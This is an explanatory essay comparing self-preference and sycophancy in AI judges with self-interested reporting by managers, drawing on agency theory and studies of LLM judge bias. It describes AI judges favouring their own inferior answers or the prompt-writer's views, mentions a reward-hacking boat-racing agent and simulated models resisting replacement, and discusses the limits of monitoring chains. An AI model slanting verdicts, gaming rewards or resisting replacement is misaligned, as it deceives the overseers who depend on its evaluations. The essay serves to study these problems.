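# Self-preference and sycophancy in AI judges compared with self-interested reporting in firms

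## What a manager's report and an AI judge's verdict have in common

An AI judge is a language model that developers ask to score, compare or approve work, usually another model's output. Researchers have found two biases in these judges, self-preference and sycophancy. Self-preference is a judge's tendency to favor its own output over another's. Sycophancy is its tendency to shift an answer or verdict toward an opinion that the prompt states or implies, whatever the evidence. Economists have long studied a similar problem in companies, called self-interested reporting, in which managers distort their reports because they expect the reader's response to bring them pay, promotions or budgets. A language model has none of these to gain, so the similarity may be close or superficial, and how close it is affects which remedies are worth trying.

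### Principals, agents and agency cost

In *Theory of the Firm*, Jensen and Meckling (1976) used the term "agency relationship" for any contract in which one party, the principal, hires another, the agent, for a job and leaves some of the decisions to the agent. They reasoned that if both parties pursue their own interests, the agent will not always act in the principal's interest.

The principal's problem is private information, meaning facts that the agent has and the principal can obtain only at some expense. *Agency Theory*, a review of the field by Zhang and Papagiannidis (2025), divides the problem by timing. Before the contract, the principal does not know what sort of agent is on offer, which economists call hidden information or adverse selection. Afterwards, the principal cannot easily see how the agent does the work, which economists call hidden action or moral hazard.

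Suppose a director puts a manager in charge of replacing the company's payroll software by June and asks for a monthly status report. In March the manager knows that testing is three weeks behind, but the director knows only what the report contains. The manager, hoping for a summer promotion, writes "on track". According to MIT Sloan Management Review's *The Pitfalls of Project Status Reporting*, many employees put a positive spin on anything they report to senior management.

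Jensen and Meckling defined the agency cost of such a relationship as the sum of monitoring, bonding and residual loss. The director might monitor the manager by hiring a consultant to go through the test logs. Jensen and Meckling also counted budget limits, pay policies and operating rules as monitoring. Bonding is effort that an agent spends on guaranteeing good conduct. For example, the manager might spend two days a month preparing a live demonstration of the finished parts, so that a false claim would show. Residual loss is the value still lost after both have done all the checking and reassuring that is worth doing. In this case, some of the delay still goes unreported, so the company cancels its old software too early and the wages go out late.

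Pay can reduce the loss by changing what the agent stands to gain. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar, 2026) gives the example of a gold mine whose owner cannot see how hard the miner works. If the miner works hard, there is a two-thirds chance of a $2,000 find; otherwise the mine yields $500. If the miner slacks, the chance of a find falls to one third. On a fixed wage, which the example sets at zero for simplicity, the miner slacks because hard work takes more effort and earns nothing extra, and the owner's expected profit is $1,000. A $100 bonus for a find makes hard work worthwhile for the miner and raises the owner's expected profit to about $1,433. The bonus works even though the owner still cannot observe effort, because the miner wants the money.

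### AI judges and chains of judges

Developers turn to AI judges because human evaluation is expensive and hard to scale, as the survey *Meta-Judging with Large Language Models* (Silva, Mendes and Gonçalo Oliveira, 2026) points out. They also do so because older automatic measures, which count the words and phrases a text shares with a reference answer, often match human opinion poorly on complex or creative tasks.

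An AI judge can give a verdict by scoring, pairwise choice or approval. In scoring, the judge rates one item on its own, say 7 out of 10. In pairwise choice, it picks the better of two answers. *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) mentions two uses for pairwise choice: evaluating models automatically, and supplying feedback from which another model learns. Through the second use, a judge's bias can affect a later model's behavior as well as a ranking. In approval, the judge passes or flags an item. In *Building safeguards for Claude*, the AI company Anthropic describes using versions of Claude as "classifiers" that watch for specific kinds of policy violation during conversations.

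In agency terms, an AI judge is a monitoring device. *Can Commercial LLMs Be Parliamentary Political Companions?* (2026), a study of language models as aides to Romanian legislators, describes the judge as assessing quality for a principal who cannot. But the judge is itself an agent, which creates what the study calls a "second-order agency problem". If most commercial models learned from similar data, the judge may miss the most common failures.

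One inexpensive response is to have another language model check the judge. Silva and colleagues' "meta-judge" receives the original prompt, the answers and a judge's evaluation, then validates, corrects or criticizes the evaluation. Other chains summarize more than they check. In Bloom, an evaluation tool from Anthropic, a judge scores the transcript of each test conversation, and a meta-judge uses the scores and summaries to write a report on the whole set. Anthropic also uses layered AI summaries to monitor use of its models and pick out conversations for human review. A level is any step at which a judge or manager receives material from below and passes a verdict up.

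A meta-judge that sees the original answers can catch a mistake in the evaluation, but one that receives only scores and summaries depends on the level below, much as the director depends on the payroll manager. Rauba and colleagues list the forms that private information takes among AI agents: text that a lower agent has read and the supervising agent has not, internal parameters that nobody can readily interpret, and reasoning that the lower agent does not pass on. The part of the agency problem that comes from private information therefore applies to AI agents with little change.

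Adding levels of checking does not solve the problem, because somebody has to check the last checker. *No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges* (2025) calls this the problem of infinite monitoring chains and notes that it is worst where nobody has the right answers to check against. Firms have a similar problem. Jensen and Meckling noted in a footnote that agency costs arise at every level of an organization, because a chief executive cannot perfectly control the divisional vice presidents.

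### Bias and noise

A judge's score can be written as *s* = *q* + *b* + *e*, where *q* is the true quality of the work, *b* is a bias that pushes the score in a particular direction, and *e* is random noise that averages zero. Averaging *n* runs of the judge divides the variance of the noise by *n* but leaves the bias unchanged. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026) similarly models AI judges' votes as comparisons affected by both evaluator bias and random noise.

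AI judges have plenty of both noise and bias. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) had two small OpenAI models, now well behind the best, judge 29 pairs of good answers 50 times each. On average, 13.6 percent of the runs went against the majority verdict on the same pair. One of the models, GPT-4o-mini, also favored the answer listed first, which won the majority on 21 of the 29 questions (72 percent). For the other model, the first answer won on 17 of 29, a lean small enough to be explained by chance. Yagubyan shuffled the order of the answers between runs, so the 13.6 percent may reflect the effect of order as well as chance.

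Repeating the evaluation reduced the noise in the verdict. On average, a majority vote over eleven runs had a 95 percent probability of matching the verdict from all fifty. But the majority vote approximates the judge's long-run verdict, which still includes its bias and may be wrong.

Using different judges is a better idea, but it helps only to the extent that their errors differ. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of any two judges in a bank of ten, and concluded that the ten carried about as much statistical information as 3.5 independent judges. The usual formula for equally correlated errors, *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*), gives the same figure and implies that, with *r* at 0.21, no number of judges would be worth more than about 4.8 independent ones. The dependence was even greater among the strong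 frontier judges they tested, including judges from different companies.

### Errors that lean without a motive

When a manager's reports are biased, people look for what the manager gains. That explanation has no obvious counterpart for an AI judge. A language model has no salary or career, and *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) observes that an AI agent faces no real consequences for breaking an organization's standards of conduct. Yet an AI judge's errors are not all random. Self-preference biases its verdicts toward its own work, and sycophancy biases them toward whoever wrote the prompt, as one would expect from an ambitious subordinate.

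One answer is that agency loss does not require a motive. Darapaneni, Padmaja and Chaithra (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, assume that an artificial agent has no interests of its own and still find three sources of residual loss. The principal cannot specify the whole objective, so an agent told to resolve support tickets quickly may close them unresolved. The agent also draws on material the principal never sees, and the principal observes the results but not the steps that led to them. They argue that incentive pay cannot address any of these problems, which leaves human review and built-in limits on what the agent can do. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) takes a similar position but classes failures caused only by a lack of skill or evidence as ordinary errors. It limits agency loss to cases where the delegation itself contributes to the failure, for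 example through a misread mandate or conduct that nobody can observe, and does not require "psychological self-interest".

Others are less sure that AI systems lack interests. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, grant that human agents have their own wants, while an AI system gets its goal from its designer. But designers express that goal through a reward function, a rule that assigns points to behavior during training, and the rule almost always captures their intention imperfectly. An OpenAI system that earned points in a boat-racing game learned to spin in circles collecting them and never finished the race. They argue that when the rule differs from the intention, the system and its designer are in effect playing against each other. Rauba and colleagues go further, arguing that language models can acquire goals that nobody gave them, such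 as self-preservation. Part of their evidence comes from simulations in which a model learned that it was about to be replaced. A judge comparing two summaries normally faces no such threat, so this evidence applies to judging only if verdicts turn out to depend on what the judge reads about the consequences.

### Four tests for an agency cost

A principal cannot tell from the size of a loss whether the agent was self-interested or mistaken. In *The principal's other problems*, Hendry (2002) assumed that human managers were honest and dutiful but fallible, and that their principals struggled to specify what they wanted. With one exception, he reached essentially the same predictions as the standard theory of self-seeking agents. If a payroll project runs late, for example, the company's bill is the same whether the manager hid the delay or misjudged it, but a bonus for candor would help only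 if the manager hid it.

Four tests can do better, and they apply equally to managers and AI judges. The direction of the bias and its response to stakes are evidence about its cause. Whatever the cause, the damage depends partly on how well the receiver can correct the bias and how much it grows along a chain.

One test of self-interested reporting is whether the bias favors the reporter's interest. The payroll manager errs toward "on track" because that report is more profitable. GPT-4o-mini's bias toward the first-listed answer fails this test because nobody gains from it. Self-preference and sycophancy are harder to classify. Their direction fits an interest, but training could also have produced habits that happen to match one, so passing the test is only weak evidence that interest causes the bias.

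Varying the stakes gives stronger evidence because it separates self-interest from habit. A self-interested manager should distort a report more when a larger bonus depends on it, and in the opposite direction when the incentive is reversed. For example, a manager whose next target depends on this year's forecast has reason to understate it. Distortion from a fixed habit would not change with the incentive. With an AI judge, an experimenter can keep the work the same and vary only the prompt's description of the consequences of the verdict. Even a clear response would need careful interpretation, since a model may react to the wording of a warning without having anything at stake.

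A bias may do little harm if the receiver can allow for it. If the payroll manager always reports two weeks less delay than there is, and the director knows it, the director can add two weeks and get the true figure. The correction fails when the size of the distortion varies in ways the director cannot see, or when the manager notices the correction and understates the next delay by more. An AI judge with fixed parameters will not change its verdicts in response, which should make correction easier. But its bias may differ between kinds of items, and a pairwise verdict such as "the first answer is better" has no score to adjust.

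The last question is whether bias grows with each level in a chain. If every level adds its own error to the score it receives, and all levels share a bias *b*, the total bias after *k* levels is *k* × *b*, while independent noise grows only with the square root of *k*. Four levels therefore have four times the bias of one level but only twice the noise. Distortion compounds when its total grows with the number of levels. This isn't guaranteed, because levels may have opposite biases, or a level that sees the original work may correct errors from the levels below. Darapaneni and colleagues use a different formula, 1 − (1 − *ε*)^*k*, for the share of the principal's intent lost over *k* steps when each step loses a fraction *ε*. With a loss of 3 percent per step, five steps lose about 14 percent and ten lose about 26 percent. They chose 3 percent to illustrate the shape of the curve, and they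 list how agency costs compound along real chains of AI agents as an open research question.

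## How pay, careers and budgets distort managers' reports

A manager who wants a promotion or a larger budget has reason to slant a report, and a sensible director expects it. Economists have asked how much the director can still learn from the report. The simplest version of the problem has one reporter, one reader and no penalty for lying.

### Why only vague reports survive

*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models a sender with better information and a receiver who reads the sender's message and then takes an action that affects them both. In the model's best-known example, the sender always wants an action higher than the receiver's ideal by a fixed amount, *b*.

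Suppose the payroll manager asks the director for extra money. The project needs between nothing and $1 million, and the director considers every amount in that range equally likely. The manager knows the exact figure, *t*. The director wants to grant exactly *t*, but the manager wants $100,000 more, so *b* is 0.1 with amounts in millions. If the director grants *y*, the director's loss is (*y* − *t*)² and the manager's is (*y* − *t* − *b*)². The manager therefore dislikes getting far too much as well as too little, perhaps because unspent money looks bad.

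Exact, honest budget requests cannot last. If the director believed every figure, a manager who needed $400,000 would ask for $500,000. The director would start subtracting $100,000, the manager would then ask for $600,000, and so on, until requests clustered at the top of the range and the director could learn nothing from them.

Vague requests can last, because a manager who exaggerates has to jump to a much larger grant. Suppose the manager can say only "small" or "large", and says "small" when the need is below some cutoff *a*. The director responds to each word with the average need behind it, which is *a*/2 for "small" and (1 + *a*)/2 for "large". A manager whose need is exactly at the cutoff must be indifferent between the two grants. The grant this manager would like, *a* + *b*, therefore lies halfway between them:

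*a* + *b* = ½ [*a*/2 + (1 + *a*)/2], which gives *a* = ½ − 2*b*.

With *b* at 0.1, the cutoff is $300,000 and the grants are $150,000 and $650,000. A manager who needs $250,000 wants $350,000. The small grant is $200,000 below that and the large one is $300,000 above it, so the manager honestly says "small".

A third message would not work here. Under the same indifference condition, each range of needs must be 4*b*, or $400,000, longer than the one below it. Even if the lowest range shrank to nothing, three ranges would take up $1.2 million, more than the $1 million available. Halving *b* to 0.05 makes room for three messages, with cutoffs at about $133,000 and $467,000. Once *b* reaches 1/4, the cutoff between "small" and "large" falls to zero. The director learns nothing and grants $500,000 whatever the manager asks for. Game theorists call this babbling. McEntire (2024), in *Dysmemic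 Pressure*, compares it to status meetings in which "we're on track" no longer means anything.

With *b* at 0.1, the manager says "small" 30 percent of the time and "large" 70 percent of the time, and the average grant equals the average need, $500,000. The director is therefore right on average but loses precision. The expected squared error is 0.083 with no report, 0.031 with the two vague messages, and zero with full honesty.

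The slant also hurts the manager, whose expected loss is the director's plus *b*², or about 0.041, compared with 0.01 if the manager could guarantee honest figures. Both would be better off if the manager could make a binding promise to tell the truth, which is one reason for the bonding that Jensen and Meckling counted among agency costs.

Crawford and Sobel proved that the sender's messages always reveal only the range that the truth falls in. Kono and Kandori (2021) later found mistakes in the proof that such equilibria exist and repaired it. Babbling is also always possible, since a manager has no reason to choose words carefully for a director who ignores them. But if the two settle on the most informative outcome available, the director does better the closer their preferences are.

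### When lying has a price

In practice firms punish false reports, and many people dislike making them. *Truth and Deception* (Bertomeu and Cheynel, 2026) analyzes a sender who gains from raising the reader's estimate but faces a penalty that rises with the square of the misstatement. If each unit of padding brings a gain of *g*, and padding by *x* brings a penalty of ½*cx*², the sender pads by *g*/*c*, so padding increases with the gain and decreases as the penalty gets heavier.

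Distortion of a known size deceives nobody, because the reader can correct for it. The director knows that the payroll manager understates every delay by two weeks, so she adds two weeks to each one he reports. But this correction can make an honest report misleading. If the manager truthfully reports a delay of three weeks, the director will believe it is five.

Heavier penalties for literally false statements can also discourage useful descriptions. Official categories often fit the facts badly, and a sender who fears punishment will stick to them even when a looser description would tell the reader more. Bertomeu and Cheynel also cite experiments in which people gave up money to avoid lying or deceiving, so real reports should be less distorted than a model of purely selfish senders implies.

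### Agreeing with the boss

The payroll manager in the budget example wants a different decision from the one the director would make. A subordinate who has no preference about the decision may also distort a report, because the boss has no good way to judge the work. Prendergast's *A Theory of "Yes Men"* (1993) analyzes this problem.

*Why Yes Men*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, explains the basic model. A boss needs to estimate some number and has a rough estimate, but an employee can produce a better one by working hard. If nobody will ever learn the true figure, the boss can judge the employee's estimate only by comparing it with the boss's own. Suppose the boss pays the employee more when the two estimates are closer. This encourages effort, because careful estimates tend to be nearer the truth and therefore nearer the boss's estimate. But it also encourages the employee to find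 out what the boss thinks.

This example uses invented numbers to show how large the effect can be. An analyst estimates from tests that the payroll software will be ten weeks late, with an error variance of 1. The director has a private estimate with an error variance of 4. The analyst guesses from remarks in meetings that the director expects a four-week delay, and this guess has an error variance of 5.

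An honest analyst could reasonably treat the director's view as evidence. The remarks predict the true delay with a variance of 4 + 5 = 9, so the analyst gives them a tenth of the weight, gives the tests nine tenths, and reports 9.4 weeks. An analyst who earns more by matching the director will instead report the best guess at the director's estimate. The tests predict that estimate with a variance of 1 + 4 = 5, and the remarks also have a variance of 5, so this analyst weights them equally and reports seven weeks.

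A director who understood all this could estimate the test result by doubling the report and subtracting their own private estimate. That figure would still contain error, because the director doesn't know exactly how the analyst read the remarks in the meetings. Its error variance is 6, compared with 1 for the original tests, and it is less accurate than the director's own estimate. Again, the director loses information but isn't systematically misled.

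Prendergast concluded that a firm may do best to give up incentive pay to keep its workers honest, even though they then have less reason to work hard. The wish to conform is also likely to make decision-making more centralized. Ewerhart and Schmitz (2000), in *"Yes Men," Integrity, and the Optimal Design of Incentive Contracts*, disputed the trade-off between honesty and effort. They showed that a well-designed contract, which they call an integrity contract, can obtain both. If they are right, yes men result from the particular contracts that firms use.

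A post on Overcoming Bias argues that a boss in Prendergast's model should hide any opinion until the last possible moment, since an employee who already knows it has no reason to do the work. But real bosses with yes men usually make their views plain. The post suggests that these bosses may want to display dominance, or that their own superiors judge them by whether their subordinates agree with them.

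*Ingratiation and Favoritism in Organizations* (Rusinowska and Vergopoulos, 2016) models this more open kind of flattery. The manager announces an opinion, tends to like workers who agree, and gives better ratings to the workers she likes. The worker then reports a weighted average of the worker's real opinion and the manager's. The weight on the manager's opinion is *τ*²/*λ*, where *τ* is the effect of the manager's rating on the worker's pay and *λ* is the penalty on the manager for biased ratings. The weight on the worker's own opinion is 1 plus the cost of effort.

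Suppose the worker's real opinion is 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1, the manager's is 0.8, and both *τ*²/*λ* and the cost of effort equal 1. The worker reports 0.4. If the rating counts twice as much toward pay and effort stays the same, the worker reports 0.6. If the rating has no effect on pay, the worker reports the real opinion, 0.2. Rusinowska and Vergopoulos cite a laboratory experiment by Robin and colleagues (2014) in which many workers moved their stated opinions toward the manager's, and workers who had performed poorly tended to move more.

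### Padded budgets and gamed targets

*Paying People to Lie* (Jensen, 2003) describes how budgets give managers two opportunities to distort their reports, once when they help set a target and again when they try to meet it.

A manager who will earn a bonus for meeting a target wants an easy one, and so forecasts low sales or high costs, a practice called budget padding. At a large beverage company, a regional vice president of sales forecast far too little demand for a holiday quarter so that he could easily beat the forecast. The operations staff believed him, and the whole region ran out of the company's core product.

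Senior managers expect padding and respond by exaggerating what their subordinates can achieve. Jensen describes one company whose budget round lasted from May to November. The chief executive and the division heads bargained over the gap between the divisions' forecasts and the profit that Wall Street expected, and better negotiators got easier targets. Over five years, the company met only one figure in its plan, net income, to which it tied bonuses. Revenues and expenses were off by at least 10 percent.

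Once the target is fixed, the bonus formula determines what a manager gains by distorting the results. In a common scheme, managers get no bonus until they reach 80 percent of the target, when they receive a lump sum. The bonus then rises with performance up to a cap at 120 percent. A manager just short of 80 percent gains by booking next year's sales early and delaying expenses. A manager who has no hope of reaching 80 percent, or who has already reached the cap, gains by delaying sales and booking expenses early, because a worse result doesn't reduce this year's bonus and makes next year's easier to earn.

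Jensen watched the managers of one manufacturer respond to their bonus targets in two ways within a few months. In September, when they were struggling to reach the targets, they announced a 10 percent price increase effective January 2, which gave customers a reason to order before the year ended. By November they could see that they would miss the targets anyway, and they announced the largest quarterly loss in the company's history.

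Some managers go as far as fraud. At the Korean unit of the speech technology company Lernout & Hauspie, managers could earn multimillion-dollar bonuses for meeting quarterly sales targets. In one quarter of 2000, 90 percent of the unit's recorded revenue came from 30 deals that it signed in the last nine days. The unit later had to cancel 21 of them because the customers could not pay. Auditors found that fictitious sales made up 70 percent of the nearly $160 million that the unit reported between September 1999 and June 2000.

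Jensen proposes making pay a straight-line function of performance, with no hurdle, cap or curve. The target then has no effect on the bonus, so a manager has no financial reason to misstate a forecast. A curved pay scale can reward managers for making results swing. Suppose a manager earns $12,000 for meeting the target exactly, $10,000 at 80 percent and $20,000 at 120 percent. Two years on target bring in $24,000, while one bad year and one good year bring in $30,000. But Jensen concedes that straight-line pay does not stop managers from overstating their results, since pay still rises with reported performance. To prevent that, firms need good controls and stiff penalties.

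His evidence is stronger on how managers distort their reports than on how much the distortion costs. Many of his cases are scandals that reached the newspapers, and he knew of no good estimate of the cost to the whole economy. His belief that firms could raise productivity by 50 to 100 percent where such schemes exist rests largely on Donald Roy's 1952 study of a single machine shop.

### Supervisors with favorites

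Some distortion comes from a supervisor's feelings about the worker being rated. In *Favoritism in Organizations*, Prendergast and Topel (1996) assume that supervisors care about their own pay and give the worker's pay a weight *η*, which is positive for workers they like and negative for workers they dislike. Each point on the rating changes the worker's pay by *τ*. The firm has its own rough measure of the worker's performance, and it cuts the supervisor's pay by ½*λ* times the square of the gap between that measure and the rating.

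Adding *x* points to the rating is worth *ητx* to the supervisor and raises the expected penalty by ½*λx*². The supervisor therefore adds

*x* = *ητ*/*λ*.

If a supervisor values an extra dollar for a favorite at ten cents, *λ* is $50 and each rating point is worth $1,000 in pay, the supervisor adds two points to the favorite's rating. If each point is worth $2,000, the supervisor adds four. If ratings don't affect pay, the supervisor adds none.

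Favoritism costs the firm money because it puts people in the wrong jobs. It also makes pay less predictable, and workers want compensation for that. Prendergast and Topel found that where favoritism does more harm than good, the firm should weaken the link between ratings and pay and rely more on facts that a supervisor cannot alter, such as seniority. They cite Freeman and Medoff (1984), who found that only 14 percent of nonunion firms based layoffs on productivity alone.

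Relying so heavily on seniority wastes some of what supervisors know. It makes sense only because supervisors distort their ratings more when more depends on them. If their errors were random noise of a fixed size, the firm would do better to weight each source of information by its accuracy. The same would apply to an AI judge whose errors did not depend on the stakes.

A side effect of penalizing supervisors is that they move their ratings toward what they think the firm already believes, because the penalty depends on how far a rating is from the firm's own measure. They understate the performance of strong workers and overstate that of weak ones, even when they have no favorites. In a 1993 working paper, an earlier version of the same study, Prendergast and Topel listed the creation of yes men among the problems with monitoring supervisors directly.

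Favoritism can even benefit a firm. Supervisors enjoy having power over other people's pay and may accept lower wages in return for it. In the version of the model where the firm can charge supervisors the right price for that power, the firm has no reason to weaken workers' incentives and may strengthen them.

### What happens when the reward changes

In all these models, the distortion serves the reporter's interests, so it should reverse when those interests do. The manufacturer that Jensen watched fits this prediction. Its managers rushed sales into the year while they could still earn a bonus, and reported a record loss once they no longer could. But this is one company, and it may have had other reasons for taking the loss.

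Distortion should also grow with the reward, and the best field evidence for this comes from football. Garicano, Palacios and Prendergast (2001), in *Favoritism Under Social Pressure*, studied Spanish referees, who have some discretion over when a match ends. The referees shortened close games when the home team was ahead and lengthened them when it was behind. They showed no such bias in games that were not close, where a few minutes would hardly matter. When the rewards for winning increased, the referees changed their bias accordingly.

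The bias also varied with the size and composition of the crowd, which Garicano and colleagues took as evidence that the referees wanted to please it. This matches Prendergast and Topel's formula, in which bias depends on how much the decision is worth to the favored side. The evidence is weaker than experimental evidence would be, because teams may also play differently when a win is worth more.

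The last prediction is that distortion should fade when the reward for it is removed, but that reward may be something other than pay. Rusinowska and Vergopoulos cite a study by Bandiera and colleagues (2009), who found that managers on fixed wages favored workers they had social ties with, regardless of those workers' ability. Favoritism didn't affect these managers' pay, and they still had their friendships as a reason for it. Berger, Herbertz and Sliwka (2011), in *Managerial Incentives and Favoritism in Promotion Decisions*, found in survey data that people rated promotion decisions as substantially better in firms where managers received performance-related pay. This would be expected if favoritism lowers the pay of managers in those firms, although the firms may also be better run in other respects.

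Managers may distort their reports even when no money is at stake. Jensen cites work by Schweitzer and colleagues (2001) indicating that the satisfaction of meeting a goal is enough to make people game it. Taking away a bonus therefore tests for self-interest only if the reporter gains nothing else from the distortion, such as a friend's gratitude or a crowd's approval.

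## How much AI judges favor their own answers

A manager who rates their own payroll project above every other project in the company may be biased, or the project may be the best one. Likewise, an AI judge that picks its own answer may be biased, or it may write better answers than other models, in which case it should prefer its own.

In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026), eight recent models answered 620 clinical questions from practicing doctors, and each model then ranked all eight answers with the models' names hidden. A judge's raw win rate, the share of competing answers it ranks below its own, mostly reflects how good its answers are rather than how much it favors them. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 ranked its own answer above 99.4 percent of the competing answers, but the other seven judges also put its answers near the top, at an average rank of about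 2. Qwen 3.8 27B, a smaller model from the Chinese company Alibaba, ranked its own answer above only 18.8 percent of the competing answers, yet still placed it about a third of a position higher than the other judges did.

### Earned and unearned preference

To measure favoritism, researchers need an independent standard of which answer is better, such as an answer key. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, 2026) defines a judge's accuracy as the share of comparisons in which its own answer is better. The judge's self-preference score is the average probability that it votes for its own answer, and its bias is that score minus its accuracy. If a judge's answer is better in 60 percent of comparisons and it votes for its own answer 60 percent of the time, it has no net bias.

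This net figure combines two kinds of mistake. Sometimes the judge votes for its own answer although the other one is better, and the rate at which it does so is its unearned self-preference. At other times its own answer is better and it votes for the other one. Recognized merit is the rate at which it avoids that mistake and votes for its own better answer. Together they give

bias = (1 − Acc) × unearned self-preference − Acc × (1 − recognized merit).

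Suppose a judge's answer is better in 60 of 100 comparisons, so Acc is 0.6. If its recognized merit is 0.85, it votes for its own answer in 51 of those 60. If its unearned self-preference is 0.4, it also votes for its own answer in 16 of the other 40. It therefore picks its own answer 67 times when that answer is better 60 times, a bias of 0.07. The formula gives the same result: 0.4 × 0.4 − 0.6 × 0.15 = 0.16 − 0.09 = 0.07.

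The net bias depends on the judge's opponents as well as the judge. If this judge faced weaker opponents and its answers were better 80 percent of the time, the same two rates would give a bias of −0.04. A judge that chose by coin toss would vote for itself half the time, so its bias would be 0.5 − Acc. If its answers were better only 10 percent of the time (Acc = 0.1), it would show a bias of 0.4 without favoring its own answers.

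Roytburg and colleagues therefore focus on unearned self-preference, which does not depend directly on how often the judge wins. But a judge that chooses at random also has a high unearned rate, and most early measurements did not account for this.

### Answer keys and gold judgments

Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, used tasks with checkable answers: 500 mathematics problems (MATH500), multiple-choice questions on factual knowledge (MMLU) and short programs that have to pass tests (MBPP+). Eleven models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families, with 3 billion to 72 billion parameters, compared their own answers with those of the same seven opponents. Each judge compared every pair twice, once in each order, and contradictory verdicts counted as a tie.

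The stronger models chose their own answers more often, and those choices were mostly correct. On mathematics problems where exactly one of the two answers was correct, Qwen2.5-72B was right about 97 percent of the time when it chose its own answer. Models that were good at a task also tended to be good at judging it, with correlations between 0.71 and 0.90 on the three tasks.

The strong models judged badly in the few cases where their own answer was wrong. When Qwen2.5-72B's answer was wrong and its opponent's was right, it still picked its own 86 percent of the time on the mathematics problems and 73 percent of the time on MMLU. Across all comparisons, it picked its own answer only 55 percent of the time on mathematics and 52 percent on MMLU. On both tasks, more skilled judges tended to favor their own wrong answers over correct ones more often.

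Many tasks that developers give to AI judges have no answer key. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Surface*, used a "gold judgment" instead, which is the combined verdict of three strong models that had no answer of their own in the comparison. They treat a judge's score for its own answer as the answer's true quality plus a bias *b*. If *δ* is the gap in quality between the judge's answer and its opponent's, the judge votes for itself with probability *σ*(*δ* + *b*), where *σ* is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. An unbiased judge would do so with probability *σ*(*δ*). The gold-judgment score is the average difference:

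score = average of [*σ*(*δ* + *b*) − *σ*(*δ*)].

If the two answers are equally good and *b* is 0.4, the judge picks its own answer 60 percent of the time instead of 50, so the score is 10 percentage points. If its own answer is much better, with *δ* at 3, the same bias adds only about 1.5 points because the judge would nearly always pick that answer even without the bias.

In one of the study's comparisons, Qwen2.5-72B and Llama-3.1-70B judged their own and each other's responses to everyday instructions from a test set called AlpacaEval. Qwen if anything underrated its own responses, giving them a win rate of 52.3 percent when the gold judgment was 54.5 percent. Without the gold judgment, Qwen would have seemed to favor itself, because Llama gave the same responses a win rate of only 50.0 percent.

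The gold judgments are approximate. They matched human annotators' choices on 74 of 100 pairs, and the stronger of two models had a win rate of 66 percent under the gold judgments and 63 percent under the annotators'. Several large models had gold-judgment scores of only 2 or 3 points, which a 3-point error could produce by itself.

Small models scored much higher. Qwen2.5-0.5B, with half a billion parameters, scored 41.7 points, compared with 2.1 for the 14-billion version, and *Beyond the Surface* concluded that larger models are less biased. This is compatible with the finding that stronger models are more likely to favor their own answers when those answers are wrong, because their answers are wrong less often. For example, a strong judge with Acc at 0.9, an unearned rate of 0.8 and recognized merit of 0.95 would have a bias of only 0.035, while a weak judge with Acc at 0.3, an unearned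 rate of 0.5 and recognized merit of 0.6 would have a bias of 0.23.

Random guessing would also produce a score of about 41.7. The tiny Qwen model's answers were compared with those of Llama-3.1-70B, which has 140 times as many parameters and should win nearly every comparison. If the Qwen model could not tell which answer was better, it would pick its own far more often than their quality justified.

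### Swapping in another model's wrong answer

An answer key can show that a verdict is wrong, but not that the judge favored its own answer. A judge that could not solve a problem will probably grade solutions to it badly, whoever wrote them. Roytburg and colleagues tested this explanation by replacing the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question.

Suppose a judge fails a mathematics problem that its opponent solves, then votes for its own solution over the opponent's with a probability of 40 percent. The researchers then have the judge compare the same correct solution with one from another model that also failed the problem. If the judge votes for this substitute with a probability of 35 percent, only the remaining 5 percentage points can come from the answer being its own. The other 35 come from the difficulty of the question, or from whatever else makes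 a wrong answer look right to this judge.

The researchers averaged this difference over the questions each judge got wrong, using every suitable substitute they had, and tested whether the average was above zero. On tasks without an answer key, neutral AI judges decided which answers were inferior. Roytburg and colleagues reran four earlier studies this way, including the two by Chen's teams, with 16 models, nine datasets and 37,448 comparisons.

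On average, the judges' uncertainty about hard questions accounted for 89.6 percent of the self-preference that the earlier methods had measured. In 28 of the 54 combinations of judge and dataset, the judge still favored its own inferior answers by a statistically significant margin. In 21, it voted for its own inferior answers no more often than for other models'.

Qwen2.5-0.5B performed at about chance level as a judge, picking its own inferior AlpacaEval responses 49.8 percent of the time and other models' inferior responses 50.0 percent of the time.

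The 89.6 percent figure understates the remaining bias in the judges that have one. It appears to be a simple average of percentage reductions, in which a judge that preferred other models' wrong answers counts as a reduction of more than 100 percent. Among the 28 combinations that stayed significant, the average reduction was about 75 percent, which leaves a quarter of the bias originally measured. That quarter may slightly overstate self-preference, because selecting significant results also selects some that were inflated by chance.

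### Which judges still favor themselves

The table gives some of the results from Roytburg and colleagues, including the largest differences. Each percentage is the average probability that the judge voted for the worse of two answers.

| Judge | Task | Own inferior answer | Other models' inferior answers | Difference (points) | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | MMLU | 65.4% | 42.1% | 23.3 | 58 |
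| Gemma-2-9B | AlpacaEval | 43.5% | 20.6% | 22.9 | 324 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | MATH500 | 54.1% | 34.1% | 20.0 | 20 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | MMLU | 62.0% | 42.7% | 19.3 | 50 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | AlpacaEval | 22.3% | 10.4% | 11.9 | 873 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | AlpacaEval | 39.1% | 32.3% | 6.8 | 2,038 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | MATH500 | 21.4% | 25.2% | −3.8 | 50 |
| GPT-4 | News summaries (CNN) | 49.2% | 67.0% | −17.8 | 59 |

The same judge can favor itself on one task and not on another. Llama-3.3-70B had the largest difference of all on MMLU and none in its own favor on the mathematics problems. Gemma-2-9B favored its own AlpacaEval responses but showed no self-preference on any of the three tasks with answer keys. Qwen2.5-72B showed significant differences in its own favor on all three, although the mathematics result rests on only 20 cases. On two sets of news summaries, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 preferred other models' inferior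 summaries to their own by 18 to 23 points.

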